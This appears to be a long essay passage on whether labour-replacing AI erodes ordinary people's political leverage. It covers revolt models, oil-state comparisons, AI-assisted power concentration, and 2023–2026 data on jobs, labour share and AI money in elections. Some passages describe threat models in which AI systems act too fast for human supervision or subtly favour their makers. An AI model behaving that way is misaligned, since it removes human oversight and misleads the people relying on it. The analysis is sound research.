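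The state would probably not lose all these needs at once. A government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies while still relying on human police, roughly as an oil monarchy does. It might also keep human judges while software drafted most of its laws. People would then keep only some of their leverage, and how much would depend on whether those still in essential jobs sided with everyone else.

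Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. They go further than most other writers in suggesting that the owners could eventually lose control too, if AI systems made decisions too fast and too complex for anyone to supervise. For that to happen, AI would have to displace labour, and owners would also have to be unable or unwilling to keep control of their machines.

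Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, separated the danger of monopoly from the loss of leverage. An economist at Oxford, he explores what he calls a tail risk, meaning an outcome that is unlikely but catastrophic, and describes three mechanisms that could amplify AI's effects:

1. Governments competing with foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and become partners of the security services.
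2. Owners and rulers no longer depend on workers, so they have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income.
3. People invest less in skills that machines will soon have, so their own abilities decline.

Only the first mechanism requires the leading companies to be protected from competition. The evidence that rivals can copy AI models within months therefore weakens that mechanism but not the other two. If fifty firms sell cheap software that replaces accountants, accountants lose their leverage just as they would if one firm sold it.

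Under Carvalho's first mechanism, an AI company could also harm a country or a business by refusing to supply it with essential software, much as the coal miners in Mitchell's account could stop a steel mill by striking. The company would need only a few people to agree, whereas a miners' strike needed thousands.

The third mechanism is the least certain. Students may see little point in learning a skill that a machine will soon have, but people also learn from machines. Carvalho notes that after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, players studied its moves and changed how they played. In 2023 a human player beat a top Go program by exploiting weaknesses that people had discovered.

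### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

*The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) bases its comparison with oil states on the claim that powerful organisations look after ordinary people both because people provide a return, through taxes or profits, and because they can affect who stays in power. The curse in the title is that labour-replacing AI would remove the return.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of the state's revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If revenue from AI companies reached such levels elsewhere, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. But Norway and Saudi Arabia have very different governments even though both get a large share of their revenue from oil, so this figure would measure a state's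 dependence on AI companies but not how it treated its people.

The best evidence in *The Intelligence Curse* complicates its argument. The evidence is a quoted comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

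Neither government needed most of its people's work to earn its income, so that need can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog point to credible threats of revolt, which pushed most Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar. His government fought the rebels and spent money on schools, clinics and roads.

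Drago and Laine accept this account but doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI. They argue that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can withdraw them later, that AI surveillance would reveal nearly all serious threats, and that cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. Oman kept its welfare state for decades after the rebellion ended in 1976, which counts against the first argument. The other two are predictions about machines that are easier to assess with the model of revolt.

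### Motive and means

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people outside the elite gain from a revolt if the elite's share of income (θ) exceeds the share of the economy that a revolt destroys (μ). Labour displacement raises θ, which gives them more reason to revolt. Automated policing may raise μ, because defeating it would take a longer and more destructive conflict. The table compares what people outside the elite would receive with and without a revolt, out of an original income of 100.

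| | Without a revolt | After a revolt, if μ is 0.3 | After a revolt, if μ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ is 0.5 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| θ is 0.7 | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| θ is 0.9 | 10 | 70 | 20 |

If μ is 0.8, the elite can take up to 80 per cent of income before people would gain from a revolt. The last row is the only one where people have so little that they would gain from even a very destructive revolt.

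Surveillance and drones may matter more for making a revolt likely to fail than for making it destructive. Suppose a revolt destroys a share μ of income, the elite's share without a revolt is θ, and a failed revolt leaves the rebels with nothing. If their chance of success is p, they gain on average when p(1 − μ) is greater than 1 − θ. With μ at 0.3, they need a 71 per cent chance of success if θ is 0.5, but only 43 per cent if it is 0.7 and 14 per cent if it is 0.9. As displacement shifts income to the elite, people have less to lose and will accept worse odds, so automated policing has to be more effective to deter them.

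The outcome therefore depends on which changes first. If displacement comes first, people have more reason to revolt and can still do so. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that μ is 0.3 and a government can collect at most half of the elite's income. Once θ reaches 0.6, promises of money can prevent a revolt only if the threat of one never goes away. Beyond 0.6, even if voters taxed the elite to the limit, they would receive less than they would from a revolt. To prevent one, the elite would have to accept higher taxes or give up some of its property.

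If automated policing comes first, θ can rise gradually without ever exceeding μ, so the elite never has to make a concession. People may see no harm in installing the policing while most of them still have jobs, since nobody has much reason to revolt at that point.

Displacement also gives the elite more to gain from a coup. If total income is 100 and a democracy taxes away half of the elite's income, the elite pays 25 when its share of total income, θ, is 0.5 and 35 when θ is 0.7. A coup that would cost the elite 30 therefore becomes worth attempting. But if the elite can move its wealth abroad, voters will tax it less and it will have less to gain from a coup, as Boix argued about earlier elites.

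Automation might even lower μ, because automated factories could keep working after a revolt if the rebels could control them. Owners could prevent this by keeping the computers in another country or arranging to shut them down remotely. The model does not determine which effect would be larger.

### Could power concentrate without a coup?

Revolts are rare in established democracies, and several writers think that power could become concentrated there without open conflict. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses AI-assisted coups and two slower routes. A few actors might become rich enough to influence or bypass governments, and people might lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together.

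The article also notes that large projects have needed many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone attempting something on this scale has to convince enough people that it is at least acceptable. A small group with a workforce of AI systems would not have to convince anyone else.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, developed this point in an interview with Qureshi, recorded in December 2025. She described labour as something valuable that everyone has and nobody can seize. That is not quite true, since slave owners and the Prussian landlords in Moore's account took labour by force. But even they had to feed their workers and guard against rebellion and escape, which an owner of machines does not have to do.

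Hadshar does not expect a country like the United States to take away the vote. In her illustrative scenario, parties use AI systems from large technology companies to help choose their candidates, so the candidates tend to approve of the companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by offering larger state payments. Voters grow richer and are content, while a small group decides foreign policy, investment and what information people see.

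Drago and Laine expect governments to cut spending on people who no longer produce anything, but in Hadshar's scenario politicians still have to buy votes. Voters would therefore secure a comfortable income, but they would have too little say to control the rules for AI. Data on incomes or turnout alone would not show this lack of influence.

### Pensioners and voters

Pensioners are a counterexample to the claim that people need to work to have political influence. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed sharp cuts to the pensions of Americans who retired early. After a public outcry, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against penalising early retirees in this way. Few of the people already drawing pensions could have gone on strike, but they voted and had strong organisations.

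One reply is that retired people live among workers, who expect to retire themselves and would have to support their parents if the state did not. The government also still depends on workers to pay taxes and keep the country running. Pensioners therefore show that a group can keep its influence without working, but not what would happen if almost everyone were in their position, because no society has tried it.

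Votes and courts do not depend on wages either. A judge can rule for someone who is unemployed, and a law against electoral fraud does not lapse when labour's share of income falls. Research on oil states supports this objection. Oil has made autocracies more durable but has had no average effect on existing democracies. *The Intelligence Curse* itself cites a 2019 finding by Masi and Ricciuti that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

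Proponents reply that formal power needs people willing to enforce it. When a president ignores a court, the outcome depends on whether officials, soldiers and police obey the president or the court. Democracies with oil have all had human officials, and most of their citizens have worked outside the oil industry. Democracies with transformative AI might have neither advantage. 80,000 Hours adds that AI could change society so quickly that elections every few years would come too late to have much influence.

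This reply is reasonable, but it does not show that democracy would fail. Voters would start with their rights intact and, while they still had leverage, could insist that people remain in charge of armed force and the courts. This objection is much weaker for people in autocracies, who have no such rights to defend. 80,000 Hours estimates that about six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

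### Work that people might keep

Many economists doubt that people would run out of paid work, even if machines were better at everything. They rely on the principle of comparative advantage, which is that each resource is best used where it gives up the least value from other uses. Suppose an hour of computing can produce ten reports worth £20 each or answer 100 customer calls worth £1 each. A person can produce one report or answer 50 calls in an hour. The computer is better at both tasks, but its owner earns £200 an hour by using it for reports and only £100 for calls. As long as computing is scarce, the owner will use it for reports and pay a person up to £50 an hour to answer calls.

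If computing becomes so plentiful that it can produce every report anyone wants, the owner will use the spare hours for calls. Suppose an hour of computing now costs £2 to run. Answering a call then costs 2p, so the person's 50 calls are worth only £1. The principle still holds, because the person still has something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone could live on. The person's leverage falls too, because an hour's strike now deprives the owner of £1 of work instead of £50.

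Much therefore depends on how long computing stays scarce. Chips, power plants and data centres take time to build, and robots may remain too expensive for much physical work. Carvalho argues that people could lose even their comparative advantage if they stopped learning the skills it depended on. He also thinks running a machine might eventually take less energy than supporting a person. But people would lose the energy they need only if owners were free to take it, so this part of his scenario assumes that governments no longer protect people.

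Customers may also prefer people for some work. Drago and Laine accept that most parents would want a human teacher, but reply that a government with no need for educated workers would have no reason to fund schools. But governments also fund schools because voters want them, so the pair's reply holds only if voters have already lost their influence, which is what the argument is meant to show.

A preference for human service would protect workers' incomes more than their leverage. Rich people who want human musicians and waiters may pay them well, but they can manage without them for a month. Soldiers, judges and tax officials matter far more for power, even if they make up a tiny part of the workforce, because they can refuse orders that most of the population would reject. But a ruler could also more easily reward, watch or replace a small group, as Chávez replaced the striking oil workers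 in Venezuela.

### Spreading ownership

Norway's public oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. A similar fund that owned AI companies could replace lost wages with returns on ownership.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that people who live on government payments instead of paying taxes need the government more than it needs them. An official could then threaten an opponent's income, much as Friedman feared under socialism. State payments may therefore solve the problem of lost income but worsen the loss of leverage.

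Shares that people own personally would give them more independence, because the shares would be as hard to take back as the land that South Korea and Taiwan redistributed. But people could sell their shares, as Harrington's nobles sold their estates. Owning shares also does not necessarily bring control. Someone whose pension fund holds a thousandth of a per cent of an AI company receives some profit but has no practical say in what the company does.

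Spreading ownership of the machines would still be a strong answer to the income link. This would be politically difficult because the owners would have to give some of them up, or let the public buy in early, while other citizens still had enough influence to insist on it.

### Rival elites

Powerful people have conflicting interests, and most of them would lose if one group took control, which 80,000 Hours counts among the main reasons for hope. Governments, rival AI companies, older industries and the media would try to protect their positions. Widespread doubts about whether AI systems reliably follow instructions might also discourage anyone from using them to seize power.

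Rivalry among elites makes a single ruler less likely, but it doesn't necessarily help everyone else. Elites have often competed by offering something to people whose support they needed. Disraeli's Conservatives passed the 1867 Reform Act while competing with the Liberals, and medieval kings and nobles competed for men who could fight. If rival elites need computers, energy and land more than people, they will bargain with whoever owns those things. In a democracy they would still need votes, so this argument also depends on how much power the vote gives people.

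Competition between states can speed up displacement. *The Intelligence Curse* draws on a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, *Anarchy as Architect*, which argues that states cannot freely choose how to organise themselves because they have to survive against other states. A government that kept people in jobs that machines could do better might lose a war or fall behind economically. Rivalry between countries may therefore weaken labour leverage even where rivalry within each country protects some freedom.

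### Citizens with AI of their own

AI could also strengthen citizens. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI made coordination easy, the majority might become much more powerful than it has been and push for its interests more quickly. 80,000 Hours suggests that competition could give everyone access to capable systems and that AI could make direct democracy more practical.

There is good theoretical reason to expect ordinary people to gain more from easier coordination than elites, because small groups already organise well, as Olson argued. Software could make it easier for large groups to find members and share costs, although each person would still be tempted to let others take the risks. But coordination is most useful to people who have something to withhold. Even a general strike perfectly organised by an AI system would achieve little if nobody needed the strikers' work.

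The example of bronze and iron in *The Intelligence Curse* suggests that a technology's cost matters more than how advanced it is. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small warrior elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large parts of the population, and both power and wealth became less concentrated. Drones have already helped both sides in some conflicts. Since the 2021 coup in Myanmar, resistance groups have attacked the army with cheap commercial drones they modified themselves, and the army has acquired more drones of its own.

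AI models may turn out to be more like iron, because anyone can download many good ones, but the chips needed to run millions of copies are more like bronze. Cheap models will help citizens a great deal if political influence depends on having one good adviser, but the owners of data centres will have the advantage if it depends on running more systems than an opponent. 80,000 Hours also warns that people may rely on advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them.

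Drago and Laine doubt that better tools for cooperation will arrive in time, because they expect AI to replace workers before it transforms how people make decisions together. They offer little evidence for that order, and the software that organises a company's work could also help a union or a political party.

### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that *Gradual Disempowerment* covers only the feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that it describes a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas in practice people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology. He thinks anticipation of advanced AI could cause major upheaval before the technology arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it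 down by withdrawing their money.

Kulveit and his co-authors do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that companies and states that hold back will lose to those that do not, and that growing corporate wealth will shape policy and public opinion. Their answer explains why resistance might fail, but not why there would be so little of it. Jedlička's criticism is fair on that point, although he shows only that conflict is likely, not that ordinary people would win.

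The revolt model depends on an order of events that could change if people anticipate displacement. Workers who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to use it early, while employers still need them and governments still rely on their taxes. They could demand ownership, legal protection or limits on automated policing. Owners and rulers who expect strikes and protests also have a reason to act early, by first automating the jobs where they expect the most unrest and by buying surveillance systems before protests begin.

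## 2023 to 2026: what jobs, incomes and politics show so far

Most studies of AI and work compare the economy before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The United States has the most detailed figures, and they do not show mass unemployment. The unemployment rate fell to 4 per cent in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although economists had expected them to add 90,000. But monthly figures are erratic, and employers had added about 70,000 jobs a month so far in 2026, compared with fewer than 10,000 a month in 2025.

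The unemployment rate doesn't count people who stop looking for work, and 178,000 people left the American workforce in November. It also doesn't capture labour displacement when workers keep their jobs. Researchers have therefore looked for AI's effects in particular occupations and age groups.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They divide occupations into fifths by exposure, meaning how much of the work a large language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth. They conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses.

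Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been had it grown at the same rate as in the rest. This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

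This gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, and basic pay did not diverge in the same way. Using data on requests to Anthropic's model Claude, the researchers also separated occupations where users mostly hand over tasks from those where they mostly get help with them. Young people's employment fell where users handed tasks over. There was no similar fall where AI mainly helped, and experienced workers in those occupations gained slightly. Brynjolfsson's distinction between automation and augmentation would predict this pattern, although users of a single AI model may not represent everyone in an occupation.

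Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already followed different paths during the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

The jobs most exposed to AI are largely jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, find a correlation of 0.77 between how occupations rank on AI exposure and how they rank on suitability for remote work, with software developers near the top of both rankings and electricians near the bottom. Remote work could reduce the hiring of beginners even without AI, because it makes them harder to supervise and slower to learn. A firm has a reason to hire someone experienced instead if it expects each trainee to take up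 more of its senior staff's time and to take longer to become useful.

They tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimated each effect separately, much higher exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both into one model, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

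Brynjolfsson and his co-authors ran a similar check on the ADP data, using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms in the data since 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth since November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 points |
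| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, not clearly different from zero |

Remote work explains little of the gap in these data, but education explains about half. This may be because something other than AI has hurt young graduates, or because AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college. In the second case, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

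The studies can both be right because they measure different things. Lambert and Schindler measure juniors' share of new hires, which would not change if a firm halved its hiring of both juniors and seniors. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors count the young people working in each occupation.

The timing is also inconclusive. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, which points to remote work as a cause. But the gap in the ADP data kept widening until mid-2026, years after the pandemic sent people home, while AI was improving quickly. Remote work could explain that only if its effect were long delayed. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and they say their results do not rule out large effects of AI on the labour market.

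Other researchers also doubt that AI is the main cause. According to OPB, an analysis by the New York Federal Reserve found that remote work, not AI, explained the rise in young graduates' unemployment. A working paper by the economist Joshua Mask finds no consistent harm to new workers in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI. This is good evidence that the job market for young workers is generally weak, but it does not explain why their employment fell in some occupations and grew in others.

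All of these studies also depend on how they measure exposure to AI. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that forecasts of which occupations and industries are vulnerable to AI differ widely. The data contradict the claim that AI has already cut employment across the economy. They show that young people's employment has fallen in exposed occupations, but it is not yet known how much of that fall AI caused.

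### A record-low labour share

In the third quarter of 2026, workers in American businesses outside farming received 53.0 per cent of what those businesses produced, the lowest share since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Over the previous year, pay per hour rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation while output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent, so workers were slightly better off but owners gained more.

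Small changes in this figure mean little, because later data often alter it. In an earlier release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the share for the second quarter at 52.8 per cent, then a record low. After a revision in the autumn, the third quarter's figure became the record low, even though it was higher than 52.8 per cent. The Bureau also measures output before subtracting the wear on equipment. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so some of the income that no longer goes to workers pays for replacing machines and does not enrich anyone.

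Much of the decline happened long before generative AI. In 2011 the Bureau reported that the labour share had averaged 64.3 per cent from 1947 to 2000 and fallen to 57.8 per cent by late 2010. The data have since been revised, so the comparison with 2026 is inexact, but on these figures 6.5 points of the 11.3-point fall came before 2011. The other 4.8 points came over the next sixteen years, and ChatGPT was available for only the last four of them. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the movement of well-paid factory jobs abroad. The growth of superstar firms may also have contributed.

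Krugman argues that the AI boom will make labour's share of income fall faster even if the technology replaces few people. He says companies are spending so much on data centres that they are crowding out investment in almost everything else, especially housing and manufacturing. A data centre employs very few people once it is running, whereas the same money spent on a factory, an office building or a warehouse would employ many more. Demand for labour is therefore lower than it would otherwise be. Krugman expects slower wage growth, or possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

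If he is right, income can move from workers to owners without any labour displacement, and the link would be stronger than studies of exposed occupations suggest. The remedy would also be different, because training programmes for people whose tasks AI can do would not help a carpenter whose employer has cancelled a housing project.

Recent job figures seem at first to contradict him. According to the Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026), spending on data centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier. Construction firms cut 4,000 jobs in 2025 but added 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026. Factories added 101,000 after cutting 113,000.

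But Krugman's claim concerns the jobs that would have existed without the boom. Suppose data centres create 50,000 building jobs while higher borrowing costs prevent housebuilders from creating 80,000. Employment statistics would include the 50,000 new jobs but not the 80,000 that were never created. Interest rates were high in late 2026, with the American government paying about 5 per cent to borrow for ten years. AI investment is only one possible reason, since inflation was above the Federal Reserve's target and the war in Iran had pushed up fuel prices. Building work also ends when the data centre opens, so the gain in jobs may last only as long as the boom.

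The data clearly show income shifting towards owners in the United States, but they do not yet establish whether AI has caused more than a small part of the shift.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Before 2025, most AI developers spent little on politics. OpenAI disclosed $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta, a much older company with many other interests, spent about $24 million in 2024. In the 2026 congressional elections, AI companies, executives and investors spent far larger sums through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they act independently of candidates.

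Two networks of committees took opposite sides on AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted a single federal framework with light rules to replace state AI laws (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First to support candidates who wanted stricter rules. A separate Meta committee opposed state regulation. The table uses election filings reported in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

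| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known backers | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by its main committee |
| Spending on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still close | 10 of 17 |

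These success rates are weak evidence of influence, because a committee that gave money only to candidates who were sure to win would have a perfect record without changing any result. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, including some with hardly any record on AI.

Alex Bores's race is more informative. Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future's network spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost in June despite this advantage, though the spending against him may have hurt. The race also mobilised people who wanted stricter AI rules, which brought in more money for their side.

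In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several candidates backed by the AI industry lost. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that Leading the Future had helped Laurie Buckhout win a crowded Republican primary in North Carolina. She lost the general election, as did Aaron Flint, whom the super PAC supported in Montana. In South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham lost despite $4.8 million in support from two committees, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

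Individual fortunes were larger than the committees' budgets. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections. About $224 million of that went to Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million.

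Anger at the technology industry explains at most part of the result. Many voters were angry about the cost of living, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Still, two thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and many Democrats campaigned against technology companies and won. Hundreds of millions of dollars were not enough to overcome a national swing when voters had noticed the issue at stake.

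Leading the Future put much of its money into primaries, where it thought it could make candidates better known and shape their views on AI. That strategy has also had mixed results. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of the state AI rules its donors oppose. But a group that wants to prevent federal regulation can succeed with the support of only 41 senators, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to pass.

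Opposing donors may partly cancel each other out, which would weaken the link between money and political influence, but they do not represent the full range of opinion. Both networks promote AI and rely largely on money from the technology industry, so a candidate who wanted to stop building data centres would have found little support from either. Money made from AI is funding political spending on a large scale, but this spending has not reliably won elections. How far it shapes legislation is not yet known, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

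### Workers whom AI companies still need

The clearest example of labour leverage in the 2026 campaign came from inside OpenAI. After the Bores race, many employees objected to Brockman's support for Leading the Future. He had already given $25 million in 2026, and he then dropped a plan to give the same amount again, according to NDTV Profit. Skilled AI engineers can easily find work at a rival, so their employer has good reason to listen even without a strike. Bad publicity may also have influenced Brockman, but the episode fits the claim that people have political influence when a company needs their work. It does not show what happens to people whom companies no longer need.

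The figures on young workers suggest how workers' bargaining power might decline without a labour dispute. People a firm never hires can't strike or organise colleagues there. Existing staff keep their bargaining power for now, but fewer new colleagues join them each year, and a union that recruits among them will shrink as they retire. Nobody has yet shown that AI is causing this.

Slow pay growth is another possible sign that workers have lost bargaining power. Low unemployment normally helps workers bargain, as Kalecki expected, yet in November 2026, with unemployment at 4 per cent, average hourly pay was only 3 per cent higher than a year earlier, the smallest rise in almost six years. But employers were also hiring far less than in 2023 and 2024, and many people had left the workforce, so the unemployment rate may make the labour market look stronger than it was. It is not yet clear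 from these data whether AI has weakened workers' bargaining power.

### What governments have done

Several decisions have favoured the owners of AI companies. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener that would have required outside audits of the largest AI models and made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. In 2025 Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, which Anthropic supported. It makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Bores's bill only after negotiating its maximum fine down from $30 million to $3 million.

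The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary promises from AI companies, including the accord they reached with the White House in September 2026. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which was close to what Leading the Future wanted.

The companies have also lost important contests. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although leading technology investors had supported the ban. The donors' preferred federal framework was still a proposal after the 2026 elections. Illinois has passed an audit law, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, has opened an inquiry into AI companies. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, will sit in the new Congress. By the elections, 43 cities had voted to restrict data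 centres.

From August 2026, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Fines of that size would matter even to the largest companies, if the Commission imposes them. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) warns that Europe still depends on foreign suppliers for most of the AI it regulates. Where there is no good alternative to a supplier, the Commission has to consider the risk that a fine would lead it to leave.

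Some of these outcomes are harder to explain without the influence of wealth because they differ from what the public wants. In a September 2025 Gallup poll cited by Gold, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development. More than a year later, Congress had passed no general law on the subject. But the American political system makes any change difficult, as the research on whose preferences policy follows also found. The same obstacles have stopped the industry from getting the federal law it wants.

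Most of these measures also have little to do with who receives the income from AI. A developer can publish a safety plan, pass an audit and still sell software that replaces every clerk in a bank. Tax law more directly affects whether companies replace workers with machines. In July 2025 Congress permanently allowed companies to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the year they buy it. This made buying a machine cheaper relative to hiring a person, whose wages companies could already deduct. The owners of AI fortunes benefit from the rule but did not create it. Business groups had wanted it long before generative AI, and a temporary version dates from 2017.

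The evidence is mixed on how far very rich owners shape the rules. Governments have sometimes acted against their wishes, so these owners do not now write the rules alone. But on tax and the division of income, the American government has done little to slow the loop in which wealth and power reinforce each other.

### How workers exposed to automation vote

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig reported in 2021 that western Europeans who were more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to support radical-right parties. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen estimated that Trump would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in the 2016 American election if robots had not spread further in the preceding years. Their estimate depends on a statistical model of a hypothetical election, but the direction of the effect agrees with the European work. People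 who lose work to machines could instead vote for a larger share of what the machines produce, as the poor majority does in models of the franchise, but studies of earlier automation mostly find a different response.

The parties that gained often did not promise more generous welfare, and existing benefits did not stop people from supporting them. One explanation is that displaced workers lose status as well as income. In 2020, the political scientist Thomas Kurer used surveys that followed the same people in three rich democracies and found that feeling left behind by other groups drove support for the populist right more than poverty did. State payments do not restore a skilled worker's standing, so a party that promises to bring back the old order, or blames immigrants and distant elites for its loss, may seem to offer more.

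*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter valued their job mainly for the money, a third for the work itself, 23 per cent for the company of other people and 17 per cent for the recognition. A fifth of workers said they would stay in their job even if guaranteed 120 per cent of their salary to leave.

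Those who worked mainly for money supported redistribution most strongly. Workers with other motives reacted more sharply when they expected AI to damage their industry, and became more likely to think that the political system was rigged. This could explain why displacement produces anger without much demand for transfers. However, people who cared most about status would give up their jobs for the smallest guaranteed income, typically 60 per cent of their salary, which fits the theory badly. Jacobs suggests that they expected to win recognition elsewhere, for example by starting a business. The survey used imagined situations and cannot show what caused people's attitudes. Jacobs works partly for Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

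The earlier findings may not carry over to AI. Robots mostly replaced factory workers, while language models are most useful in office jobs. Office workers are more likely to have degrees and may turn to different parties. In the American elections of 2026, many voters who were worried about AI chose Democrats who campaigned against the industry. No one has yet shown how people who lost work to AI voted.

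Parties have hardly begun to offer compensation. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) used a language model to classify what politicians in 33 national parliaments said about AI and work between 2023 and 2026. Fewer than 1% of the 1.5 million speeches dealt with the subject, and the share was still below 1% in 2026. The researchers then sorted the responses that speakers proposed.

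| Response | Share of responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Helping firms and public bodies adopt AI, or investing in it | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting its use | 21.8% |
| Training workers | 20.6% |
| Compensating people who lose work or income | 2.3% |

Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties mostly presented AI as an opportunity. Social democrats saw threat and opportunity about equally, but leaned towards adoption. Greens were evenly split between encouraging AI and regulating it, and only the radical left mainly wanted restrictions. Parties spoke more positively about AI when they were in government than when they were in opposition.

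Radical-right parties sided with the mainstream right in favour of AI adoption, although workers at risk from automation are more likely than others to support radical-right parties. If such a party wins the votes of worried workers by campaigning on immigration and then helps companies adopt AI faster, the companies' owners get the rules they want without lobbying or paying for them.

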